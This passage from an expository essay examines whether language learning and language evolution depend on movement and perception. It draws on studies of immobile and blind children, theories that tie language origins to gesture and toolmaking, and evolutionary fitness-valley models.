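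Movement may matter more for some words than for others. Frewin and colleagues surveyed the parents of 83 children aged 6 to 24 months and found that motor skill was more closely linked to the verbs a child understood than to the nouns. One likely reason is that parents name what a baby is doing. Frewin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which walking babies on the move heard twice as many verbs about getting around as crawling babies of the same age. If walking helps because it leads babies to hear more verbs, they could get similar exposure in other ways.

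The connection also varies between children and over time. Belia, Vihman and Keren‐Portnoy (2025), in *Exploring Developmental Connections*, followed 51 British children and found that the links between vocabulary, sleep and getting around changed as the children grew. The Transmitter, a news site about brain research, describes a study in which autistic children didn't show the usual growth in vocabulary after learning to walk, so walking alone is not enough to produce that growth. Children can also begin learning language before they walk, since the crawlers in Walle and Campos's study already understood dozens of words. Finding out whether children can master grammar without walking requires studying children who never walk.

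### Children who can hardly move

In 1962 the psychologist Eric Lenneberg described an eight-year-old boy who had never been able to speak because he was born unable to control the muscles involved. The boy still understood English well enough to follow complicated spoken instructions and answer yes-or-no questions. So a child can learn to understand a language without ever speaking it. But since this boy could carry out the instructions, he must have had plenty of experience handling things.

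Children with more severe disabilities often do worse at language. Redmond and Johnston (2001) review studies in which children with severe speech and physical impairments, as a group, understood less language than expected for their age. But many of these children also have cognitive impairments. In one study of 48 children with cerebral palsy, three quarters scored below the 5th percentile on non-verbal tests. Cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain, and that damage could harm language directly as well as through the loss of movement.

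Spinal muscular atrophy offers a better test. In this inherited disease, the spinal nerve cells that control the muscles die. Sieratzki and Woll (2002), in *Toddling into language*, studied children with the disease aged 18 to 35 months. Their vocabulary was normal, and they were early to over-regularise, or apply a grammatical rule where it doesn't belong, such as saying "goed" instead of "went". Adults don't say "goed", so a child who does must have picked up a rule. Sieratzki and Woll suggest that these children were building their grammar while other toddlers were busy with the physical world. If so, learning to move may take time or mental resources away from learning grammar, though over-regularising is only one sign of grammatical progress.

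Better evidence about grammar comes from older children with type 1 of the disease, who without treatment never learn to sit up by themselves. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 untreated children aged 3 to 11, all on mechanical ventilation. Many could barely speak and none could take an ordinary test, so an examiner pointed to the possible answers one at a time and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary by moving the eyes or eyebrows.

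The children's median IQ on a test of visual patterns was 120, above the population average of 100. Thirteen of them also completed a grammar test, in which they heard a sentence and chose the matching picture from four. Their median score was at the 50th percentile for their age. One five-year-old girl scored 6 out of 64 for movement and 2 out of 10 for speech, yet reached the 75th percentile in grammar.

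Zappa and colleagues included only children who could clearly signal yes and no, and excluded those with complications such as epilepsy, so the group may have been more able than most children with the disease. This could bias an estimate of average ability, but even one child who understands complex sentences without ever having sat up or crawled shows that understanding them doesn't require those skills.

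More recent results from treated children are less encouraging. Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, tested 32 children aged 18 to 30 months with type 1 who had received one of the new drugs after their symptoms began. Their median language score was 80, where 100 is average. Children with better hand skills tended to have much higher language scores (a correlation of 0.75), and adjusting for strength and overall movement made little difference. The researchers suggest that handling objects may help children form concepts. They also consider that hand skills and thinking may share parts of the brain, or that severe disease may impair both.

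*285th ENMC international workshop* (Gómez-Andrés, Farrar and colleagues, 2026), a report by an international group of specialists, favours the last explanation. The group surveyed 16 treatment centres, which typically estimated that about a third of children with type 1 had delayed language, social difficulties or broader cognitive problems. Speech was more affected than comprehension. Some children who had started treatment before any symptoms appeared also had delayed speech, even though they had little or no trouble moving. The group hypothesises that the protein shortage in this disease affects the developing brain, starting before birth.

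If that is right, poor language in these children is weak evidence that language depends on movement, because the disease may have caused the problem directly. The children who learned grammar are still as informative as before, because they learned it despite both their immobility and any effect of the disease on the brain. A comparison of the two Italian groups also gives some evidence against language depending on movement. The treated children had a median movement score of 51.5 out of 64, and the more severely affected of the untreated children had a median of 13, yet the untreated children did better at language for their age. The groups differed in age and took different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

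### Reading the word "kick"

People who can move might still use their motor abilities to understand words about movement. In 2004 Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned people's brains while they silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". *The time course of action and action-word comprehension in the human brain* explains that these words make a good test because different parts of the motor cortex control different parts of the body. Reading a word for a leg, arm or face action activated areas near those that move that part of the body. Many researchers concluded that understanding "kick" consists partly of rehearsing a kick.

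Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza offered another interpretation in 2008. A reader might understand "kick" first, and activity might then spread to the motor cortex because the idea of kicking is strongly associated with the movement. They compared this to Pavlov's dogs, which learned to salivate at the sound of a bell but didn't need to salivate to recognise it.

Both interpretations predict activity in the motor cortex, so finding more of it can't show which is right. Experiments also don't find it consistently. *At the Mercy of Strategies* describes one that found it for simple action verbs but not for longer verbs built from them. *Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* describes another in which sentences about actions activated a neighbouring planning area but not the primary motor cortex. Hauk and Pulvermüller themselves later wrote with Mollo,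 in *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words* (2016), that important questions about how this activity affects language were still unanswered.

Studying people who cannot rehearse the movement is more informative. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) describes J.R., a patient who gradually lost tissue in the brain areas that control action. Over three years he had increasing difficulty performing actions, but he still recognised them as quickly and accurately as healthy people. Other patients with damage to these areas have trouble recognising actions, but their damage usually extends to other parts of the brain.

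Vannuscorps and Caramazza also tested eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms. An actress mimed 20 actions, such as playing the guitar, and the participants watched longer and longer clips of each until they could name it. They needed to see no more of each action than 27 people with ordinary arms did. So they could name these actions correctly without having performed them in the usual way.

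Many people born without arms use their feet instead, and might understand hand movements by relating them to foot movements. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the eight had no legs either, and she named all 20 actions in another set of mimes.

The researchers then made the task harder by reducing a moving actor to 12 dots of light at the main joints. They compared seven of the participants, leaving out the woman without legs:

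| | Arm actions named (of 20) | Other actions named (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| People born without ordinary arms | 10 | 18 |
| People with ordinary arms | 14 | 17 |

The figures are medians. The participants named almost all of the same arm actions when they saw them in ordinary video, so they knew the actions and only had trouble with the dots. In an earlier study of five of these people, Vannuscorps and Caramazza had concluded that vision alone was enough to recognise actions even in such sparse images. They now think that silently imitating a movement helps people recognise it when the view is poor, perhaps partly because imitation keeps the movement in memory for longer.

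This gives the motor system a real but limited role, and it fits Mahon and Caramazza's view that people can understand an action without rehearsing it. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* similarly found that some people born with paralysed faces recognised other people's expressions efficiently. But all these tests used pictures or films of actions. They are evidence about the meaning of words such as "strum" only because knowing what strumming looks like is a large part of knowing what the word means.

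### Words for things nobody has shown them

Blind children learn words for sights as well as for sounds and textures. *Language and Experience* (1985), by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, follows a blind girl called Kelli. When someone told Kelli to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. When she was told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it. When she was then told she could look, she explored it all over with her hands. She had taken "look" to mean exploring with her hands, a sensible meaning for someone who learns about things by touch. She also learned that physical objects have colours and ideas don't, though she couldn't tell what colour anything was.

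Blind adults know a good deal about how things look. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults blind from birth to sort and rank animals by appearance. The blind participants largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and texture, but much less about colour. If blind people learned about appearance by remembering descriptions, we would expect the most agreement about colour, which sighted people find easiest to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer much of what they knew from the kind of animal and where it lives.

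The blind participants' knowledge had gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that blind and sighted participants both ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants ranked bears above cows. In another study it describes, most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately but didn't use colour when sorting them into groups. Colour seems to play little part in how they think about these foods.

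Other recent studies have found the same mixture of shared knowledge and missing detail. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) reports that when blind and sighted people listed the features of things and mimed those things without speaking, their responses had much in common and differed most for animals. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind people tended to rate different birds as more alike than sighted people did. Missing such detail doesn't mean lacking language, since many sighted people can't tell an elm from a beech. Sight adds detail to what a speaker knows about the world, but people can learn to speak about the world without it.

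Hearing isn't necessary either, since deaf children who grow up with a sign language learn it from the people around them. A few people have learned a language with neither sight nor hearing. The best known is Helen Keller, whose teacher spelled words into her hand, but she could see and hear until she was 19 months old and may have kept something she learned then. Marie Heurtin, born in France in 1885, was deaf and blind from birth. When she was ten, a nun at a convent school near Poitiers took away a pocket knife she loved and made the sign for it against her hands. Marie got the knife back when she made the sign herself. She went on to learn more signs, a finger alphabet and braille.

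### Some sense and some movement

Marie Heurtin could feel and move, and the children with spinal muscular atrophy could see and hear. The people born without arms could see, hear and, in most cases, walk. Each case shows that a person can learn language without a particular ability, but none shows that a person could learn it with no sight, hearing, touch or movement. One kind of experience may make up for the lack of another, so every human learner may still need at least one good sense and some way to respond.

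Studying a person with no senses at all could not show whether language requires perception, because no words could reach that person. Their failure to learn language would show only that learners need some form of input. An informative test would need someone like Mandelkern and Linzen's imaginary Izzy, who receives text but perceives nothing else.

These people also inherited brains that evolved in animals that could see and move. In the study of blind people's ideas about birds, participants who had never seen an animal still showed the usual specialised brain activity for living things. That activity could come from what they had heard and touched, or partly from rules of brain growth that evolved in sighted ancestors. A child who has never crawled may benefit in the same way from ancestors who did. An immobile child can master grammar, but this doesn't show that an artificial neural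 network could do so without a body, because the network has no such ancestors.

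## Theories that language grew out of hand control, gesture and toolmaking

Our ancestors climbed, grasped and threw things, and according to several theories, their skill with their hands and mouths gave people brain circuits that they now use for language. Even the children who learned grammar without ever sitting up would have inherited these circuits. These theories rely on *exaptation*, the use of a trait for something other than the purpose it first evolved for. Feathers are a standard example, because dinosaurs had them before any could fly.

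In a 1977 essay, "Evolution and Tinkering", the French biologist François Jacob compared natural selection to a tinkerer, who uses whatever is lying around and might turn an old bicycle wheel into a roulette wheel. Lungs, for instance, began as part of the gullet in fish that swallowed air. But making something from an old part doesn't mean it requires that part, since a roulette wheel can also be made without a bicycle wheel.

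### From grasping to speech

In the early 1990s, researchers in Parma recorded single neurons in F5, an area of the macaque brain that helps control the hands. Some, now known as *mirror neurons*, fired both when a monkey grasped something and when it saw a person or another monkey do the same. F5 seems to correspond to part of Broca's area, a region of the human frontal lobe that neurologists have long linked with speech. Damage there can also impair signing in deaf people, so the area's role isn't limited to the voice.

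In 1998 Giacomo Rizzolatti and Michael Arbib combined these observations in the *mirror system hypothesis*. Communication works only if the receiver takes a signal to mean roughly what the sender meant by it. Neurons that respond to an action regardless of who performs it looked like a possible starting point for this shared meaning. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, give a recent version of the steps that followed:

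1. Our ancestors could imitate in a simple way, as apes do. An ape notices what another is trying to achieve at each stage, then finds its own way there by trial and error.
2. They became able to break an unfamiliar performance into parts and copy the movements themselves, sometimes roughly succeeding at the first attempt.
3. They began to pantomime, which means performing an action without its object in order to communicate.
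4. Groups shortened their pantomimes and agreed on what they meant. Flapping the arms might mean "bird" or "flying", so people modified the gesture to tell the two apart. Arbib calls the result *protosign*.
5. The brain systems behind protosign extended their control to the voice, and sounds acquired agreed meanings too.
6. Grammar developed through cultural change, with little or no further change in the genes.

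Mirror neurons explain little of this. Monkeys have them but hardly imitate, and nobody can have a mirror neuron for an action they haven't learned. Arbib and Cuccio now write that mirror neurons "play little role in the theory", which they have renamed the Beyond the Mirror Hypothesis.

The neuroscientist Gregory Hickok had attacked broader claims about mirror neurons, most fully in his 2014 book *The Myth of Mirror Neurons*. One of his main objections was that people can understand actions they cannot perform. Arbib and Cuccio describe an experiment that illustrates this. People watched silent films of a person talking, a monkey smacking its lips and a dog barking. Their mirror system responded strongly to the person, modestly to the monkey and not at all to the dog, though people easily recognise a bark. Even imitation may not depend on the supposed mirror regions. *Are there dedicated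 neural mechanisms for imitation?* (2023) found no activation there when people copied hand actions, but plenty in mainly visual areas towards the back of the brain.

The rest of the sequence could still be right without the mirror neurons. The psychologists Michael Corballis and Michael Tomasello have argued that language began with gesture, largely on the basis of behaviour. Apes learn and adapt their gestures much more readily than their calls. Tomasello also pointed to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language, which he thought would be almost impossible to explain if people had adapted only to vocal language. *Reflections on the “gesture-first” hypothesis of language origins* replies that this would make just as much sense if people had adapted to both speech and gesture, and that there is no reason to think symbols began in only one of them.

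If gesture did come first, a theory must explain why nearly all hearing communities now talk. Speech leaves the hands free and works in the dark, and Corballis suggested that the change was gradual. Vicario (2013), in *FOXP2 gene and language development*, explains that mouth movements could have joined hand movements in a combined system. Adding sound would then have made the mouth movements easier to distinguish. But *The Structural Effects of Modality on the Rise of Symbolic Language* argues that such accounts lack a working mechanism for converting gestures into vocal signs. Arbib answers that an open-ended system of meanings would have created pressure for better control of the voice. Such pressure would have made vocal control useful, but it doesn't explain how the brain acquired it.

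Peter MacNeilage traced speech to the jaw rather than the hands. In 1998 he argued that syllables developed from the jaw's repeated opening and closing in chewing, sucking and licking. Primates use a similar cycle to communicate when they smack their lips at one another. Adding voice to the cycle produces something like a vowel when the jaw is open and something like a consonant when it is closed, as in a baby's "bababa". Speakers could then have learned to vary the vowels and consonants independently. In 2012 Asif Ghazanfar and colleagues published X-ray films of macaques that gave this idea some support. The monkeys smacked their lips about five times a second, close to the rhythm of human syllables, but chewed only about half as fast. Lip-smacking therefore looks like a better model for speech than chewing.

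MacNeilage's theory explains some of the form of speech, but it can't explain language in general, because sign languages have words and grammar even though signers don't use the jaw to make syllables.

Songbirds and parrots have no hands but can learn new sounds, an ability that evolved more than once. This is a problem for any theory in which learned control of the voice has to come from control of the hands. *Birds, primates, and spoken language origins* contrasts gestural theories with a *motor theory of vocal learning*, in which a more general system for controlling movement became adapted to the voice. The motor theory fits birds better, but birdsong isn't language, so birds show only that learning sounds doesn't require hands.

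### Nested actions and nested sentences

Other theories are about grammar rather than words or sounds. In "The scientist whom the poet admires writes an article", the clause "whom the poet admires" sits inside another clause, so a reader has to keep the scientist in mind until the main verb, "writes". Many practical tasks have a similar structure. Someone making tea has to boil water, which first requires filling the kettle.

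The psychologist Patricia Greenfield studied how young children nest cups of different sizes. The youngest tend to put one cup into another and stop. Later they put several cups, one after another, into the same large one. Eventually they can put a small cup into a medium one, then move the pair as a unit into a large one. A speaker does something similar when joining "the" and "scientist" and then using the whole phrase as the subject of a sentence. In 1991 Greenfield proposed that part of the left frontal lobe around Broca's area initially supports both skills, and that separate circuits for language and for handling objects develop from about the age of two. She also suggested that the two skills share an evolutionary origin.

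Researchers can look for such structure in the distant past by studying stone tools. The earliest well-defined stone industry, the Oldowan, consisted mainly of sharp flakes struck from a larger stone. The makers of the later Acheulean hand-axes had to shape the whole stone. To thin it, they had to remove a suitable flake, which might first require preparing the edge. Dietrich Stout and colleagues have analysed sequences of toolmaking actions as if they were sentences, looking for rules that describe them. Key reports that they needed more complex rules for late Acheulean toolmaking than for Oldowan toolmaking.

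Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, trained people to make Oldowan and Acheulean tools. It is hard to scan someone's brain while they are hitting a rock, so participants were scanned while they looked at unfinished tools and either predicted what a planned action would do or decided whether it was a good strategy. The task affected activity in the dorsal prefrontal cortex, part of the front of the brain, and the effect was larger in people who more often judged strategies correctly. Those people were also better at making Acheulean tools, but not Oldowan ones.

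Making hand-axes seems to require more strategic planning than making simple flakes. The connection with grammar is less direct, because the dorsal prefrontal cortex isn't Broca's area, and plenty of planning involves no language. *Shared Brain Lateralization Patterns in Language and Acheulean Stone Tool Production* (2013) found that blood flow shifted similarly between the two sides of the brain during language and knapping, but two tasks can favour the left side without using the same circuits. According to *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* (2023), researchers still don't know exactly how the demands of toolmaking could have led to the changes seen in human evolution.

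### A stone's throw

The neurobiologist William Calvin thought the important skill was throwing. In his Scientific American article *The Emergence of Intelligence*, he explains that someone raising a cup can correct the movement on the way, but a throw is over before the brain can use feedback from it. Corrections are largely ineffective in movements that last less than about an eighth of a second, so the brain has to plan the throw's whole sequence of muscle contractions beforehand.

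A thrower who lets go slightly too early or too late will miss. Calvin calls the range of release times that would still hit the target the *launch window*, and calculates that it becomes eight times narrower when the distance to the target doubles. Single neurons are not precise enough for this, but the brain can average their timing. If each neuron's errors are independent of the others', the typical error of the average of *n* neurons is

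σ ÷ √*n*

where σ is the typical error of one neuron. To make the error eight times smaller, √*n* has to be eight times larger, so the brain needs 8² = 64 times as many neurons. If the same rule holds, doubling the distance again would take 4,096 times as many as the original throw.

Calvin suggested that this large sequencing system could also arrange movements of the mouth, and eventually words. In his account, selection favoured better throwing because it brought more meat, and the first benefits to language were a by-product, a "free lunch". Selection favoured language itself only later, once it helped its users enough.

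Fossils support part of this account. The shoulder began to approach its modern form with *Homo erectus*, although the oldest known shaped wooden spears date only from about 400,000 years ago. Key notes that other great apes throw things, but usually underarm, over short distances and with poor aim.

The link to language is much more speculative. Calvin relied on the finding that many stroke patients with language problems also struggle to perform unfamiliar sequences of arm and hand movements. But a stroke can easily damage two neighbouring areas, so the two problems needn't have a common source. Speaking also differs from throwing, because a speaker has to produce sentences that nobody has said before, while a skilled thrower tries to eliminate variation in the release. Calvin's system might explain the speed and precision of speech, but not how speakers put one clause inside another.

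### Learning to knap with and without speech

The need to teach toolmaking may have favoured language. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, tested whether speech would help with such teaching. They gave 184 adults five minutes each to learn Oldowan flaking. The adults learned in chains, in which a trained experimenter taught the first person, who taught the second, and so on. There were six chains for each of five methods of learning. The researchers then weighed, measured and graded more than 6,000 pieces of flint.

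| What the learner had to go on | Usable flakes made by the first learner | Chance that a blow produced a usable flake |
|---|---|---|
| The finished flakes only | 15.8 | 3% |
| Watching the tutor | 18.3 | 4% |
| Simple teaching, such as correcting the learner's grip | 19.6 | 6% |
| Teaching with gestures | 21.7 | 7% |
| Teaching with speech | 25.2 | 10% |

The figures are estimates from a statistical model. Watching the tutor gave little or no clear advantage over examining the flakes. Teaching helped, and speech seemed to help most. *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language* (2018) treats the advantage of speech over gesture in this experiment as not significant, but Morgan and colleagues report strong evidence of a difference across their six measures of performance.

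None of the methods preserved the skill for long. By the fifth learner, people taught through speech did about as badly as everyone else. Their tutors soon stopped passing on the importance of the striking angle, though advice about where on the edge to strike lasted longer. Morgan and colleagues blame the five-minute lessons, which they admit are unrealistically short for a skill that takes years to master. They expect that more time would at first widen the differences between the methods.

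They conclude that dependence on stone tools would have favoured each small improvement in communication, from simple teaching up to language. Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), in *Teaching to make stone tools*, compared imitation, gesture and speech among 30 novices and also interpreted the results as supporting a link between toolmaking and the origin of language. *The origins of language in teaching* adds that words had to be learned because a fixed set of inherited calls could not have kept up with tools and ways of finding food that differed from place to place and changed over time.

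But the pressure to teach may have been weak when tools were simple. *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022) argues that people don't have to learn early stone-flaking from others. The participants in Morgan's experiment had also been talking all their lives. Ancestors who had never had language may have been better at learning without it than these participants were when stopped from speaking for five minutes.

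The experiment shows that speech can help people make tools. A theory that language depends on toolmaking needs evidence that toolmaking aids language.

### Training with pliers

In 2021 Simon Thibault, Claudio Brozzoli and colleagues reported such an effect in *Science*. Inserm's *Using Mechanical Tools Improves Our Language Skills* (2021) describes the method. French speakers read sentences in which one clause interrupted another, then judged whether statements about who admired whom were true. They then spent 30 minutes putting small pegs into holes with 30-centimetre pliers and took the language test again. They did better on the hardest sentences. People who had handled the pegs with their bare hands, or had done no training, did not improve in this way.

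The effect also went the other way. Practice with complex sentences, but not with simpler ones, improved people's performance with the tool, according to the study's abstract, reproduced in Bownds (2021), *Coevolution of tool use and language*. Brain scans showed similar patterns of activity during both tasks in the *basal ganglia*, a group of structures deep in the brain that help to select and sequence movements. The experiments involved 244 people, Thibault and Brozzoli report in The Conversation's *Tool use and language skills are linked in the brain*. In *Tool use and syntactic skills improve each other via shared neural patterns*, Brozzoli, Thibault and colleagues suggest that language gradually took over functions that had evolved to control movement.

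Py and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and complex tool use improve language syntax comprehension*, tested whether practising nested actions helps people understand nested sentences even without a tool. Of four groups of 20, two used a tool and two used their bare hands. In each pair, one group practised single movements and the other practised nested sequences of up to three movements. Only the two tool groups improved at understanding sentences. The group that used a tool for nested sequences also got better at the more complex sentences in particular.

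This result is a problem for Greenfield's idea, because nesting actions by hand had no detectable effect on language. The researchers suggest that using a tool adds its own level of structure, because the brain has to treat the tool as part of the body and plan the hand's movements around it. That may be right, but the more specifically the effect depends on tools, the less it supports a general connection between grammar and physical action.

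Fan, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that tool use and grammar share some circuitry. In *Causal evidence for a shared mechanism linking language and tool use*, they asked 100 people with brain damage to match spoken sentences to pictures and to show how to use ten household tools. Those who did badly at one task tended to do badly at the other (a correlation of 0.53). The correlation was still 0.32 after the researchers controlled for knowledge of single words and the ability to copy movements that involved no tools.

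Fan and colleagues think that a distant goal determines the early steps both in forming a sentence and in gripping a tool. People hold scissors differently to cut with them than to move them, and a speaker's message limits which words can come first. Damage to the putamen, part of the basal ganglia, was associated with both poorly formed sentences and the wrong grip on tools. One area of the cortex showed a similar pattern, but only the putamen also matched the results of a separate brain-scanning experiment.

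In that part of the study, the team examined 40 adults who were born deaf. Some had learned to sign from birth, while the others had started at an average age of about seven. The early signers used tools better, although the groups were similar in age, education and non-verbal intelligence. Differences in signing experience can't fully explain the gap, because the late signers also did worse on the tools used in both studies than hearing people with much less signing experience. Early experience of language may therefore train circuits that people also use for tools. The finding is consistent with a shared mechanism, but it isn't evidence that children must become good with tools before they learn grammar.

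### The brain's language network

Other brain research seems to contradict the idea that language and action share brain mechanisms. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, that respond to language. Researchers can find these areas in a few minutes by comparing a person's brain activity during sentences with their activity during strings of made-up words. The network responds to speech, writing and signing, and is used in both understanding and producing language. Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish it from the areas that plan mouth movements, whose activity doesn't depend on what the words mean.

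Pritchett, Hoeflin and colleagues (2018), in *High-level language processing regions are not engaged in action observation or imitation*, tested whether the brain's language network also responds to actions. They located the network separately in each of 77 people, because its exact position varies and averaging many brains can make neighbouring areas appear to overlap. The participants then watched films of moving hands, faces and bodies, and some also imitated movements. Most of the language areas responded little or not at all, and generally no more than they did to made-up words. The exception was an area in the angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, which also differs from the rest of the network in other ways and may respond to pictures in general.

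These results conflict less with those from the basal ganglia than they first appear to. Pritchett and colleagues studied areas of the cortex, and they did not vary how deeply one action was nested in another in their films. The cortex could hold knowledge of words and constructions while the basal ganglia help arrange both words and movements. Fedorenko and colleagues say researchers are still working out what deeper brain structures contribute to language.

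Two studies from 2026 help define the borders of the language network. *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found that, in 52 people, the network responded more to sentences than to made-up words in all six tasks. In *A cortical gradient in area 55b links language and somato-cognitive action networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an area that changes gradually from a front end connected with the language network to a back end connected with a network for action. Talking requires some such connection, whether or not language evolved from movement.

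Pritchett and colleagues don't think their findings rule out an origin in gesture, which they still consider perhaps the most plausible one. As people acquired more words, language could have taken over areas of its own in the expanding cortex, so the areas that handle language today need not also handle gesture, even if language began as gesture. The findings do count against the stronger view that people still understand sentences mainly with the machinery for understanding actions.

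### Grammar for thought

In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky propose that grammar began in private thought rather than communication. They think a small genetic change gave one person an operation called *Merge*, which combines two items into a new unit. Merge can combine "the" with "book", then combine the result with "read", and so on indefinitely. This would have helped that person even with nobody to talk to. In their view, speech and signing came later, as ways of expressing what Merge had built.

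One of Berwick and Chomsky's arguments is that grammar does not depend on the order of the words. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", "instinctively" describes "swim", although "fly" is closer. A system that evolved to arrange sounds or gestures in time might have linked "instinctively" to the nearest verb. If they are right, theories about hands and mouths explain how people came to express their thoughts but not how grammar began.

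Fedorenko and colleagues distinguish the brain's language network from the systems people use for reasoning. That separation is surprising if grammar evolved to make reasoning possible, but a separation in people today can't settle how language began.

The linguist Cedric Boeckx, who reviewed their book, disputes that grammar needed a wholly new ingredient. In an exchange of letters in Inference (2017), he argues that every component of language may be old and only the combination new. David Lobina replies that nobody has found anything like the representations of human language in other species, and that researchers shouldn't assume these representations will break down into older parts. Boeckx's position is closer to Jacob's view of evolution as a tinkerer, and it has the practical advantage that biologists can use it to decide what to look for.

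### What a motor origin would establish

| Theory | What it would establish if true |
|---|---|
| Imitation and gesture | How human ancestors came to share meanings |
| Chewing and lip-smacking | Where spoken syllables came from |
| Nested actions | A source for grammar and, in Greenfield's version, an early link between grammar and handling objects in children |
| Throwing | Where the brain got a system for fast, precise sequences |
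| Teaching toolmaking | One reason why language was useful |

Even if these theories were all correct, they would describe how language evolved in one lineage. To support evolutionary dependency, they would also have to show that natural selection had no other route to language. The mirror system hypothesis includes no argument for this, and the theories suggest several possible routes.

Greenfield's theory comes closest to developmental dependency. It would predict trouble with grammar in children who had never been able to put one cup inside another. But when Zappa and colleagues tested untreated children with spinal muscular atrophy, the children typically did as well at grammar as others their age, so a child evidently doesn't have to practise nested actions to understand complex sentences.

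Shared circuits don't establish constitutive dependency either. Damage to the putamen can impair both sentences and tool use because both rely on it, even if grammar doesn't need tools. Arbib and Cuccio themselves deny that all language use draws directly on the body. They hold that "grasp" can do so, while "justice" is highly abstract, but they think abstract language builds on bodily experience both in evolution and in children's development.

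Fan and colleagues' methods provide a small piece of evidence against constitutive dependency. They checked their scoring of the patients' sentences with the Stanford Parser, a program that has no hands but can identify which words in a sentence belong together and how the resulting phrases fit inside one another. Its measure of complexity correlated fairly well (0.57) with their judgments of whether sentences were well formed. However, parsing is only a small part of language, and the program depends on people who built it and analysed sentences for it to learn from.

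## How the need for immediate advantage restricts the order of evolution

Even if language grew out of skills with the hands and mouth, the reason may be that natural selection had to start from something that already worked. *Incremental fitness* is the requirement that each heritable change help its carriers, or at least not harm them much. An ability that takes many changes can evolve only if its unfinished versions meet this requirement. That restricts the order in which abilities can appear, whether or not one ability needs another to work.

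### Two mutations that help only together

Imagine a population of 10,000 microbes that reproduce by dividing, and two possible mutations, A and B. The table gives the average number of surviving offspring, compared with an ordinary microbe, in two invented cases.

| Mutations carried | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| B only | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Both | 1.10 | 1.10 |

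A microbe with both mutations does equally well in either case. But in case 1, microbes with only one of the mutations do worse than those with neither or both. Biologists call these less fit intermediate forms a *fitness valley*.

Suppose each mutation occurs in one birth in a million. One of the two will then appear about every 50 generations. In case 1 the new mutant's line shrinks by 5 per cent a generation, so the mutant has about 19 descendants (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ and so on) before the line dies out. The chance that one of them also acquires the other mutation is 19 in a million, so the first microbe with both will take about 2.6 million generations to appear. Even then its line will probably die out by bad luck while it is still small.

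In case 2, about one in ten new mutants leaves descendants that eventually take over the population. Both mutations should become universal within a few thousand generations.

Populations can cross valleys, and large ones do so more easily. With a million microbes instead of 10,000, the first double mutant in case 1 would appear after about 26,000 generations. But large animals have small populations and long generations, so a valley that bacteria cross easily could stop a species of large animal for as long as it exists.

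### Eighteen orders out of 120

Selection can restrict the order of changes even when none of them does any harm. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied five mutations in a bacterial gene for an enzyme that destroys antibiotics. Together the five increase resistance to the drug cefotaxime by a factor of about 100,000. The team made all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured how much of the drug each could withstand. Here are the results for two of the mutations, without the other three:

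| Mutations present | Drug needed to stop growth (micrograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.088 |
| A42G only | 0.088 |
| E104K only | 0.13 |
| Both | 1.4 |

If E104K comes first, it raises resistance by about half, and A42G then raises it another elevenfold. If A42G comes first, it has no effect, so selection does not spread it. Both orders lead to the same enzyme, but only the one that starts with E104K gives an advantage at every step.

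Five mutations can occur in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. Weinreich and colleagues found that resistance rose at every step in only 18 of them. Those 18 were far from equally likely, and the team estimated that evolution would follow one of the two to four most likely orders about half the time. The order matters partly because some mutations repair damage done by others. The mutation G238S helps the enzyme break down the drug but makes it less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable, which is of little use until G238S has made it unstable.

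The count of 18 depends on the assumption that a mutation with no effect never spreads, but such mutations sometimes spread by luck. Evolution can also take a detour, gaining a mutation and losing it later. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* presents these detours as helping adaptation. It still found that a few paths accounted for most of the probability.

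Weinreich and colleagues made every combination directly, without having to follow any of these paths, including combinations that selection would be unlikely to reach. The restriction on the order in which the mutations could evolve therefore came from selection for resistance, and the finished enzyme would work the same way whatever its history.

### Programs that evolved to compare numbers

A new ability usually takes far more than five mutations in one gene. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) watched more complicated abilities evolve in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves. Copying sometimes introduces errors, so the programs vary, and they compete for space and running time. Each experiment started with 3,600 identical programs, each 50 instructions long, that could only copy themselves.

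A program that performed any of nine logic functions on strings of binary digits got extra running time, so it could copy itself faster. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings and writes 1 wherever their digits match and 0 wherever they differ, so that 1011 and 1001 give 1101. The programs' only logic instruction was *nand*, which gives 0 when both digits are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, more than any of the other eight functions. The simplest functions doubled a program's running speed, while EQU multiplied it by 32.

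| Functions that earned running time | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
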